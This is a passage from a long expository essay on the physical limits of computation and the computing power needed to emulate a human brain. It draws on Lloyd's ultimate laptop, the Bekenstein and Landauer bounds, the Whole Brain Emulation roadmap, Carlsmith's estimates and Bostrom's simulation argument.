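A system of average energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second. It can reach this rate by alternating between two states, each an equal superposition of the energies 0 and 2E. The maximum rate for a long sequence of different states is half that, 2E/h. From this lower rate, Margolus and Levitin calculate that an extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second to a computer.

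Earlier theorems had used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. They left open whether a system with low average energy but an enormous spread could change arbitrarily fast, and the new theorem showed that it could not.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that each operation moves some part of the machine to an orthogonal state, and showed that a Toffoli gate can do this at the full rate of 4E/h. If all the laptop's energy goes into such gates, it performs

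4mc²/h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second,

which is four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because a million gates with a millionth of the energy each run a million times more slowly.

Some small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the bound allows. In those that store bits in atomic nuclei, the bound depends on the energy of the interaction between a nucleus and a magnetic field. These computers are slow because that energy is a tiny fraction of their total energy, nearly all of which remains in the mass of their particles.

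Using the whole of mc² is therefore a large assumption. The theorem counts only energy above the ground state, and Margolus and Levitin note that if a system can't have energies below some level, the counting should start there. A cold lump of iron has plenty of mass, but it could use the energy of that mass to compute only if its protons and neutrons turned into radiation. Lloyd allows for this because black holes could form and evaporate inside the laptop, and that process would not preserve the particles.

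Entropy limits the information that any system can store, as *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics* notes, so the laptop's memory depends on its maximum entropy. Lloyd estimated this maximum by treating the laptop as a litre of pure radiation, whose entropy is 4E/3T. With an energy of mc² for one kilogram, the radiation has a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvins, and the memory is

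I = 4E / (3kT ln 2) ≈ 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd remarks that this memory, at nearly 600 million degrees, would look like a thermonuclear explosion. A larger, cooler machine with the same energy could store more, but memory grows only as the fourth root of volume, so doubling the memory takes sixteen times the space.

Errors create entropy that the laptop has to get rid of, and its surface can radiate only a limited number of bits per second. Lloyd calculates that the laptop will overheat unless fewer than about one operation in 10¹⁰ goes wrong. Even then it gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the sun, and has to replace all of its energy in less than a nanosecond. He takes this as a clear reason to run the laptop more slowly than the laws of physics allow.

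He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stored a bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second. Sandberg gives the same switching rate as the maximum for molecular computers, since faster switching involves more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. Moving data in and out would be a problem here too. At 10¹² bits per second, a single channel would need about 3,000 years to read a memory of 10²³ bits.

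### The Bekenstein bound

Lloyd's memory estimate assumes that the computer consists of radiation. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit that applies to any contents. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Sandberg explains the bound by saying that a limited region with limited energy allows only a limited range of positions and momenta, and quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to divide that range into ever finer distinguishable parts. With E = Mc², the formula comes to 2.58 × 10⁴³ bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A proton could hold only 44 bits. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the limit is

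2.58 × 10⁴³ × 1.5 × 0.067 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

This figure is the most information anyone could need to specify the exact physical state of a brain, or of anything else with the same mass and size. It does not estimate how much a brain remembers. If the same mass became radiation in the same sphere, Lloyd's formula would give about 3 × 10³¹ bits, so Sandberg treats the radiation formula as a much stronger limit in practice. Storing one bit per atomic nucleus would give roughly 10²⁵ bits.

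### Compressing a computer into a black hole

By the Bekenstein bound, squeezing a given mass into a smaller space reduces the information it can hold. The squeezing ends at R = 2GM/c², where the object becomes a black hole. Putting that radius into the bound gives

I = 4πGM² / (ħc ln 2),

which is exactly the amount of information that physicists assign to a black hole of mass M. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and a memory of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, a little under five petabytes. By contrast, a black hole the size of a brain could hold about 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but it would have more than seven times the mass of the Earth.

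Compressing a computer lets its parts communicate faster. In the time light takes to cross the one-litre laptop, each of its bits can flip about 10¹⁰ times. The laptop is therefore suited to parallel work, which splits into many pieces that need little data from one another. In the black hole, a signal can travel round the edge in less time than a bit takes to flip, so every step can use the results of all the others. This suits serial work, in which each step depends on the last. The figures below are Lloyd's or follow directly from his.

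| One kilogram in the form of | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Time for a bit to flip (s) | Time for a signal to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Radiation, one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ |

It is doubtful whether a black hole could do useful computation. Lloyd suggested programming one by choosing the matter that forms it, then reading the answer from the radiation it emits as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation preserves the information, and we don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to settle whether it does. A one-kilogram black hole would last only about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough time for about 10³² operations.

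Lloyd was less hopeful twenty-five years later. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out that the number of operations a black hole performs in its lifetime far exceeds the number of bits it can store, so even rare errors would overwhelm it. By their formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate at most about one error per 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. They call this problem physically intractable even for very small black holes, and expect that decoding the radiation could also be extremely hard.

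### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's count of operations depends on his assumption that each one leads to an orthogonal state. *Ultimate Limits to Computation* (2021) traces the assumption to his choice of gates, which are quantum versions of classical logic gates and so turn one definite string of bits into another. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer's operations need not satisfy this assumption.

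Jordan's design adapts a scheme of Richard Feynman's. A computation of G gates becomes a line of G steps, and a "clock" made of quantum bits records the current position on the line. Each time the clock advances one place, its interaction with the data applies the next gate. Jordan spreads the clock over about G positions at once, as a broad wave that travels along the line. Moving the wave forward by one place hardly changes it, so it has to travel roughly its own width to reach an orthogonal state. If the clock were at one definite position at a time, every move would lead to an orthogonal state and the usual limit would apply. Broad waves also have very little energy.

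Jordan adds a stretch of steps that do nothing at each end of the line, so that the wave starts before the first real gate and finishes after the last. The wave passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. The whole computation takes about as long as a machine with so little energy would need to flip one bit. The exact timing of each gate is uncertain, but these uncertainties are linked, so the gates still act in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, measuring the machine at the end gives the finished answer at least 88% of the time.

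This is all consistent with the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Jordan accepts that energy limits how many orthogonal states a machine can pass through, but denies that the number of such states measures how much it has computed. He suggests that a conjecture in Bennett and Landauer's 1985 article may have anticipated this. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, repeats his point that energy alone doesn't determine the speed of computation. Reilly and Lloyd still use energy to count operations, which is reasonable for a machine that applies a separate bit-flipping pulse for each gate, but not every machine has to work that way.

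Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, and he considers which further assumptions might rule it out, such as a limit on the strength of interactions. If that strength is fixed, his machine needs less energy as the computation gets longer, but it doesn't speed up. To keep getting faster on a fixed amount of energy, it would need interactions whose strength grew at least in proportion to G. It is an open question whether any design can reach unlimited speed when both energy and interaction strength are limited.

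Another possible assumption combines a maximum signal speed v with a maximum density ρ of quantum bits. Neighbouring bits are then about ρ^(−1/3) apart, and a gate acting on two of them takes at least

t ≈ ρ^(−1/3) / v.

If bits are stored on atoms 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, a signal moving at the speed of light takes 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between neighbouring bits. Jordan is wary of using the Bekenstein bound to set a maximum information density for all possible machines, because ordinary ideas of distance may fail where quantum gravity matters.

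Nobody knows whether such a low-energy machine could correct its errors. The clock in the basic design also needs about one extra quantum bit for every gate, so it would be enormous for a long emulation. More compact clocks are possible, but they require more quantum bits to interact at once.

Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram is an optimistic estimate for one broad class of machines, not a proven maximum. The figure of 10⁴⁰ for ordinary matter is also an estimate, but it is a more plausible target for engineers.

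### Signal delay

A civilisation that wants more computing power can use more matter, but its data then have farther to travel. Sandberg measures the problem by the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is the number of steps a component could perform while a signal crosses the machine. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its cells take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. The microprocessors of 1999 had an S of 0.01 or less.

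One of Sandberg's designs, which he calls Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. A diamond sphere much larger than this would collapse under its own weight. Light travels from the centre of Zeus to the surface in

9,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.03 seconds,

and from one side to the other in 0.06 seconds. The processors lie in a thin layer at the surface, on average 12,000 kilometres apart, and each switches about once every trillionth of a second. S is therefore about 4 × 10¹⁰, and a processor that requests data from a typical distant one could perform 80 billion steps before the reply arrives.

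This wait doesn't matter if the processor has other work to do. But a single mind has to combine information from many of its parts, for instance to make a decision. Suppose a thought requires a hundred signals across the whole mind, each depending on the one before. Together, the signals take 0.1 seconds in a human brain and 6 seconds in Zeus, even if the processors take no time. A larger machine can do more at once, but any thought that involves all of it takes longer. Doubling Zeus's diameter would double the delay.

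Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across, because the human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds and light takes 100 milliseconds to travel that far. At that size, a signal could cross the mind only once every tenth of a second. If the mind needs a hundred crossings in that time, the maximum falls to 300 kilometres, and such a mind running a million times faster could be at most 30 centimetres across.

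Dividing up the work reduces the problem of communication delays. In people, fast low-level systems handle much of perception and behaviour before slower high-level systems become involved. Sandberg thinks a very large mind could have many more levels, with the highest working very slowly. Another of his designs is a swarm of machines orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the sun, where a message between distant parts takes 660 seconds on average. Local parts of the swarm could still react at once, but a decision involving the whole swarm would take many minutes.

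Signal delay would not slow the wilderness-lovers down if they wanted to emulate many separate candidates, because each emulation could run in its own small region without exchanging data with the others until it had finished. The delay would matter if they wanted to run one very large mind quickly.

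## How much computation does it take to run a human mind?

Published estimates of the computation needed to run a human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail a model has to reproduce. A kilogram of ordinary matter could perform perhaps 10⁴⁰ elementary operations per second, which is far more than the lowest estimates require but less than the highest.

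### From groups of neurons to single molecules

A human brain contains about 10¹¹ neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The pulse arises when charged atoms (ions) flow through protein pores in the cell's membrane, and the pores' behaviour depends on the chemistry around them. A model of the brain can include detail down to any of these levels, from whole neurons to their chemistry.

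*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, distinguishes eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated. It estimates the speed a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at every level except the two coarsest, which treat the brain as a set of functional modules or connected regions. Each level also includes nearly everything tracked at the coarser levels.

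| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ions in small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
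| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10 | Position and velocity of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 11 | Quantum states of molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

The speeds come from multiplying the number of things to track, the FLOPs it takes to update each one, and the updates each needs per second. At level 6, for example, there are 10¹⁸ concentrations, each taking 1,000 FLOPs to update, 10,000 times a second:

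10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

For single molecules, the same calculation is 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴³, which is 10¹³ times the figure for level 9. A factor of 10⁴ comes from tracking more things. The other 10⁹ comes from more frequent updates, because molecules move so fast that the model has to update them every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", and their own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. This tenfold difference matters little because the table spans 28 orders of magnitude. The memory required grows more slowly than the speed required, but it could still be a problem at the molecular level. A computer that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus would need about 250 kilograms of matter to describe the molecules of a 1.5-kilogram brain.

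### Which level is enough?

A model can leave out fine detail if the larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. It lets a programmer emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. Turbulent water has no such separation, so predicting its large movements in detail requires following the small ones too.

Nobody knows whether the brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be. Synapses are a plausible place, because a simple rule for how strongly a synapse transmits might replace all the chemistry inside it. But experimenters have influenced an animal's perceptual decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so a small disturbance can sometimes grow into a different choice. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants expected the answer to be at levels 4 to 6, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per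 second. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, until researchers learned what they could safely leave out.

No emulation, however detailed, would match the original brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in their starting state keep growing. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that meets this standard may act differently from the original, but only in ways the original might well have acted.

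Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) wrote in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the right level of detail was still an open question. They give the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second, leaving out its 10⁴³ for single molecules, and call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions may or may not be essential. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle this, and recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. In these animals, researchers could record the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same individual and find out which details a faithful model needs.

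### Counting operations neuron by neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues also made their own estimates, starting from the computation needed to simulate one neuron. The least demanding common model treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when the charge reaches a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOPs per millisecond.

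With 10¹¹ neurons, the leaky model comes to at most 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons divided into five compartments each, at 1,000 FLOPs per compartment, come to

10¹¹ × 5 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

These totals leave out the synapses, which usually take most of the computation because each neuron has thousands of them. A program that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every tenth of a millisecond makes 10¹⁹ updates a second. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives about one spike a second, it makes only 10¹⁵ updates a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such event-driven programs to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude in practice, though by less in dense networks that fire often.

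One estimate covers two versions of a human brain, one with leaky neurons and simple synapses, the other with five-compartment neurons and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. By this estimate, either version would need a large cluster of AI chips, but no larger than the largest then in existence. xAI's Colossus, one such cluster, had 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ low-precision FLOP per second. The roadmap's figure of 10²² for level 5 is higher partly because it allows for about 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. A handful of compartments may be enough in many situations, but nobody has shown that five would preserve a particular person's behaviour. Neither version includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a person emulated this way could not form new memories.

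It is easy to make mistakes when scaling up from a model of one neuron to a whole brain. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that running a fruit fly's brain takes 10⁹ FLOP per second if only the signals between neurons count, and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The larger figure looks about 10,000 times too high, because it multiplies the computation needed to simulate one neuron by the number of synaptic signals per second instead of the number of neurons. A fly has roughly 10⁵ neurons, which at 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP per second each would need about 10¹¹ FLOP per second. That fits better with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that a single modern graphics chip could run a fly's brain.

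Memory and data transfer may be harder requirements for hardware to meet than raw speed. Between 2004 and 2024, the speed of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold, while their memory grew only about 540-fold. Moving data between chips has also become a bottleneck. In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, which took 50 days to compute one second of activity. He had no room to store the connections, so his program regenerated them as needed. That works for an invented network, but simulating a particular person would require storing that person's actual connections.

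### Matching the brain's abilities

A computer might be able to do everything a brain does without copying how the brain does it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do this, given the right software. His report predates Zanichelli and colleagues' and answers a different question. The wilderness-lovers could use such a machine to think as well as a music-lover does, but they wouldn't learn from it what any particular music-lover would choose.

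Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. For instance, if 10¹⁵ synapses each receive one spike a second and each spike takes one FLOP to model, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible on this method, and he thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger than those for higher ones.

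The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and estimated about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure that the programs do everything the retina does. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells would imply higher totals.

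The communication method compares how much data brains and computers move. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, reasons that a spike timed to the nearest millisecond within a second carries about 10 bits, because it could fall at any of 1,000 moments. From this and the total length of the brain's fibres, he estimates that the brain sends about 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ over short ones. A V100, a graphics chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, moves more data than that at both scales. If brains and chips balance communication and computation similarly, a brain computes at most about as much as a V100. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, and Carlsmith says he hasn't vetted these estimates.

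Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus. His figure has nevertheless become a common reference point. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second as a unit of comparison, but denies that this rate would reproduce a mind.

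### Dividing the brain's power by the Landauer bound

Carlsmith's remaining method, the limit method, uses physics to find a ceiling. The brain runs on about 20 watts and loses its heat to blood and tissue at about 310 kelvins. If it spent all that power on erasing bits at the Landauer bound, it could erase

20 W ÷ (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 310 K × 0.693) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If a computer needs at most one FLOP to reproduce what the brain does with each erasure, it can match the brain with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

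The physicists Joe Carlsmith consulted had few objections to the limit on bit erasures but more to converting that limit into FLOPs. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel is very convinced that the brain can't erase more than about 10²² bits per second. He accepts the rest of the argument if an ordinary computer can simulate the brain's way of computing with modest overhead, and he would be fairly shocked to learn that it can't. He expects the brain's actual computation to be far below the limit, because most of its heat comes from keeping cells alive.

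David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, has more doubts about the calculation. Landauer's original formula describes a single drop in entropy with one source of heat. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, the brain constantly takes in new information, performs many computations at once, exchanges heat with several surroundings and has bits that are correlated over long distances. Wolpert accepts the figure as a rough first bound, but thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project.

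Christiano objects that energy spent on erasure can't by itself limit the number of operations, because a reversible machine can perform any number of them while erasing almost nothing. If some molecule in the brain multiplied large tables of numbers reversibly, a bound based on Landauer's principle would miss that work. The reversible-computing specialist Michael Frank likewise says, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, that nobody can yet rule out useful near-reversible processes in the brain, though he suspects that any such effects are small. He also suggests that logic operations might be a better unit than FLOPs. Riedel suggests this too, because logic operations are more directly connected to erasures.

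Christiano's point shows that the limit method is not a proof, but it gives little reason to think the ceiling is too low. A reversible computer has to control every detail that could disturb it, whereas neurons waste energy by relying on diffusion and on signals large enough to stand out from noise. The physicist Jared Kaplan thinks the brain's true figure is many orders of magnitude below the ceiling. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he compares the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election. Christiano himself gets a lower ceiling from the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the work of one FLOP, so he is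 very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP per second would be enough.

But none of these upper limits applies to an emulation. A digital computer may need many operations to imitate one step of a cell's chemistry, so Wolpert warns that emulating the brain could take substantially more computation than doing the same tasks another way. Simulating a cup of tea molecule by molecule would also take an enormous number of FLOPs, even though the tea computes nothing useful. The roadmap's 10²⁵ for metabolites can therefore exceed 7 × 10²¹ without contradiction.

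### The minimum power of an emulation

The Landauer bound can also be used to calculate a minimum power from an assumed number of operations. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that starting from an assumed number "will give you any answer you want". He was discussing an estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that seemed to imply at least 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. His warning also applies to the table below, where the assumed number of operations determines every result.

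Erasing a bit at 300 kelvins releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. One column is based on the assumption that each operation erases one bit. Because a FLOP takes many elementary steps, another column uses 10,000 erasures per operation, a round number chosen for illustration. The last column gives the operation rate as a fraction of Lloyd's limit for one kilogram, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, with each operation counted as a single step.

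| Operations per second | Minimum power, 1 erasure each | Minimum power, 10,000 erasures each | Fraction of Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (level 3) | 3 microwatts | 30 milliwatts | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 10²² (level 5) | 30 watts | 300 kilowatts | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10³⁰ (level 9) | 3 gigawatts | 30 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10⁴³ (level 10) | 3 × 10²² watts | 3 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The 30 watts for 10²² operations per second is close to the brain's own 20 watts only because the limit method got 10²² by dividing those 20 watts by the Landauer energy per operation. The match therefore isn't evidence that the brain works near the Landauer bound.

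For a computer that erases data as it runs, heat is a far tighter constraint than speed. In the 10³⁰ row, with 10,000 steps per operation, a milligram of matter running at 10⁴⁰ steps per second per kilogram would be fast enough, but it would have to shed 30 terawatts of heat. At the level of single molecules, with the same number of steps per operation, running one mind in real time would take most of the sun's output. Running the emulation more slowly reduces the power but not the energy for each second of experience. At level 5, with one erasure per operation, an hour of deliberation takes at least 100,000 joules at any speed.

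Reversible computing could avoid most of this heat. Wolpert argues that a reversible machine has to erase everything it stored before anyone can use it again, which cancels the saving. But Bennett's method of uncomputing leaves only the input and the answer to erase, and Riedel points out that for most interesting computations these are tiny compared with the intermediate results. This is true of an emulation, whose starting state at level 5 takes about 10¹⁶ bytes, while each simulated second takes 10²² operations. The powers in the table are therefore not minimums for a reversible machine.

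### Quantum detail

At the finest level, a model would have to track the quantum states of the brain's molecules, and ordinary computers are very badly suited to this. One quantum bit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, so describing it takes two numbers, one for each possibility. Each additional quantum bit doubles the count, so *n* of them take 2ⁿ numbers. Lloyd's kilogram of radiation, with its memory of 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, would be full at 104 quantum bits even if each number took up only one bit. Some quantum systems have much shorter descriptions, but no known method shortens the description of every system.

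Some supporters of quantum theories of mind think the important states are in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁶ of them. If each held one quantum bit and all were linked, a classical description would need 2^(10¹⁶) numbers, which is a figure about three million billion digits long. If the links existed only within cells, the brain would be equivalent to 10¹¹ quantum computers of about 130,000 quantum bits each, and no ordinary computer could simulate even one of them using a full description of this kind.

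A quantum computer would avoid the explosion that makes the classical description too large for any imaginable memory, because its quantum bits can take on the superpositions directly. It would need about as many quantum bits as the system it simulates. If each part of that system interacts with only a few neighbours, the number of gates grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts and the number of time steps. The roadmap allows for 10¹³ to 10²⁰ time steps per second. At one gate per part per step, the microtubules would take 10²⁹ to 10³⁶ gates per second, and the brain's 10²⁶ atoms would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁶. A real machine would need many more, not least to correct errors. Still, the largest of these figures is tens of thousands of times below Lloyd's limit for one kilogram.

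The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2000 that minds don't need quantum detail. A superposition of possibilities lasts only until something around it records which one is the case. In a warm, wet brain, constant collisions with surrounding particles do this almost at once, a process known as decoherence. After that, the possibilities behave like the outcomes of a coin toss, which an ordinary computer can imitate with random numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom report estimated lifetimes of 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds for superpositions involving ions in a firing neuron and microtubules. Neurons work over milliseconds, about ten billion times longer than even the longest of these lifetimes, so the superpositions would vanish too soon to affect a thought.

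Supporters of quantum theories of mind, including the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, replied that cells may have mechanisms that protect superpositions for much longer. This isn't obviously physically impossible, but a mechanism would have to close most of that ten-billion-fold gap. Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and of no mental ability that seemed to require them. They added that if single cells had such enormous computing power, it would be hard to explain why animals evolved large brains, since neurons use so much energy.

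An emulation doesn't have to recompute the quantum mechanics underlying chemistry at every moment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect simulations of individual atoms to supply coarser models with numbers such as how readily an ion channel opens. Atomic simulations typically cover only nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best machines, while a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that, if the quantum theories are right, scanning a human brain would be a bigger obstacle to copying it than computing power. In that case, the wilderness-lovers, who can't scan a music-lover anyway, would need a quantum computer to run whatever mind they guessed at.

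## Must the world around a mind be simulated too?

A brain emulation computes each neuron's next state from its current state and the signals reaching it. In a living person, many of those signals come from the eyes, ears, skin and internal organs. Without these signals the emulation would still run, but it would show only what the person does in darkness and silence, with no body. To find out what someone does in a particular situation, the emulator must supply the signals the situation would produce. That is why Lewis spoke of putting the replica of a person in a replica of the predicament.

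At one extreme, the emulator could simulate all the matter around the mind, down to some smallest scale, and derive the mind's sensory signals from the physics. At the other, it could compute only what the mind would see, hear and feel at each moment. Video games are close to the second extreme, since they draw the walls in the player's view without computing the molecules inside them.

### Bostrom's estimate for all of human history

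Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The argument depends on an advanced civilisation having enough computing power to run such simulations, so Bostrom needed to know how much a simulated world would take.

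He estimated the computation for every human life so far as

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second,

and gave the answer as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The inputs actually multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, but Bostrom says that an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't matter much. He compares the total with a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even at the corrected upper figure, that computer would need only 15 millionths of a second.

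The estimate assumes that a brain model needs little detail below the level of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated that a model that tracks ions in small compartments of each cell would need 10²² FLOP per second, and one that tracks where protein complexes are would need 10³⁰. Counting each FLOP as one operation, the planetary computer would need about 1.5 seconds with the first model and about five years with the second.

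Bostrom also assumes that simulating the surroundings adds almost nothing to the computation required. Human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so even with the least demanding brain model, a simulator could use a million operations per bit before the world took as much computation as the brain. Whether a million is enough depends on how much unobserved activity must be simulated to work out what each bit should be.

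Nick Bostrom thinks very little of the world around a mind has to be simulated. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and keep only compressed descriptions of distant stars. Objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but the simulator can fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look through a microscope. If somebody notices a mistake, the simulator can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation without the mistake.

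Computers are Bostrom's main exception, because their results depend on huge numbers of unseen steps and people can check them. For example, someone who uses a computer to factor a large number can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the simulator has to find the real factors too. In 2003 Bostrom thought this would take relatively little computing power, but he noted that simulating our machines might eventually take more than simulating our brains. By his estimates for a human brain, a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with its peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, already has the computing power of a thousand to a million people.

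### Vazza's calculation

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated what it would take to simulate the matter itself. He assumes that a complete simulation of an object of radius R and energy E has to store as many bits as the Bekenstein bound allows. He then multiplies that number by the Landauer bound, kT ln 2, with T set to the 2.7 kelvins of empty space. The ln 2 cancels, which leaves

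energy to encode = 2πkTER / ħc.

Dividing the encoding energy by E, the energy the object already contains, gives a ratio of 2πkTR/ħc, or about 7,400 for every metre of radius. By this method, encoding any object with a radius of more than about 0.14 millimetres takes more energy than its whole mass would yield.

Vazza applies the method to three cases. In the first two, the simulation includes detail down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail.

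| Simulated system | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

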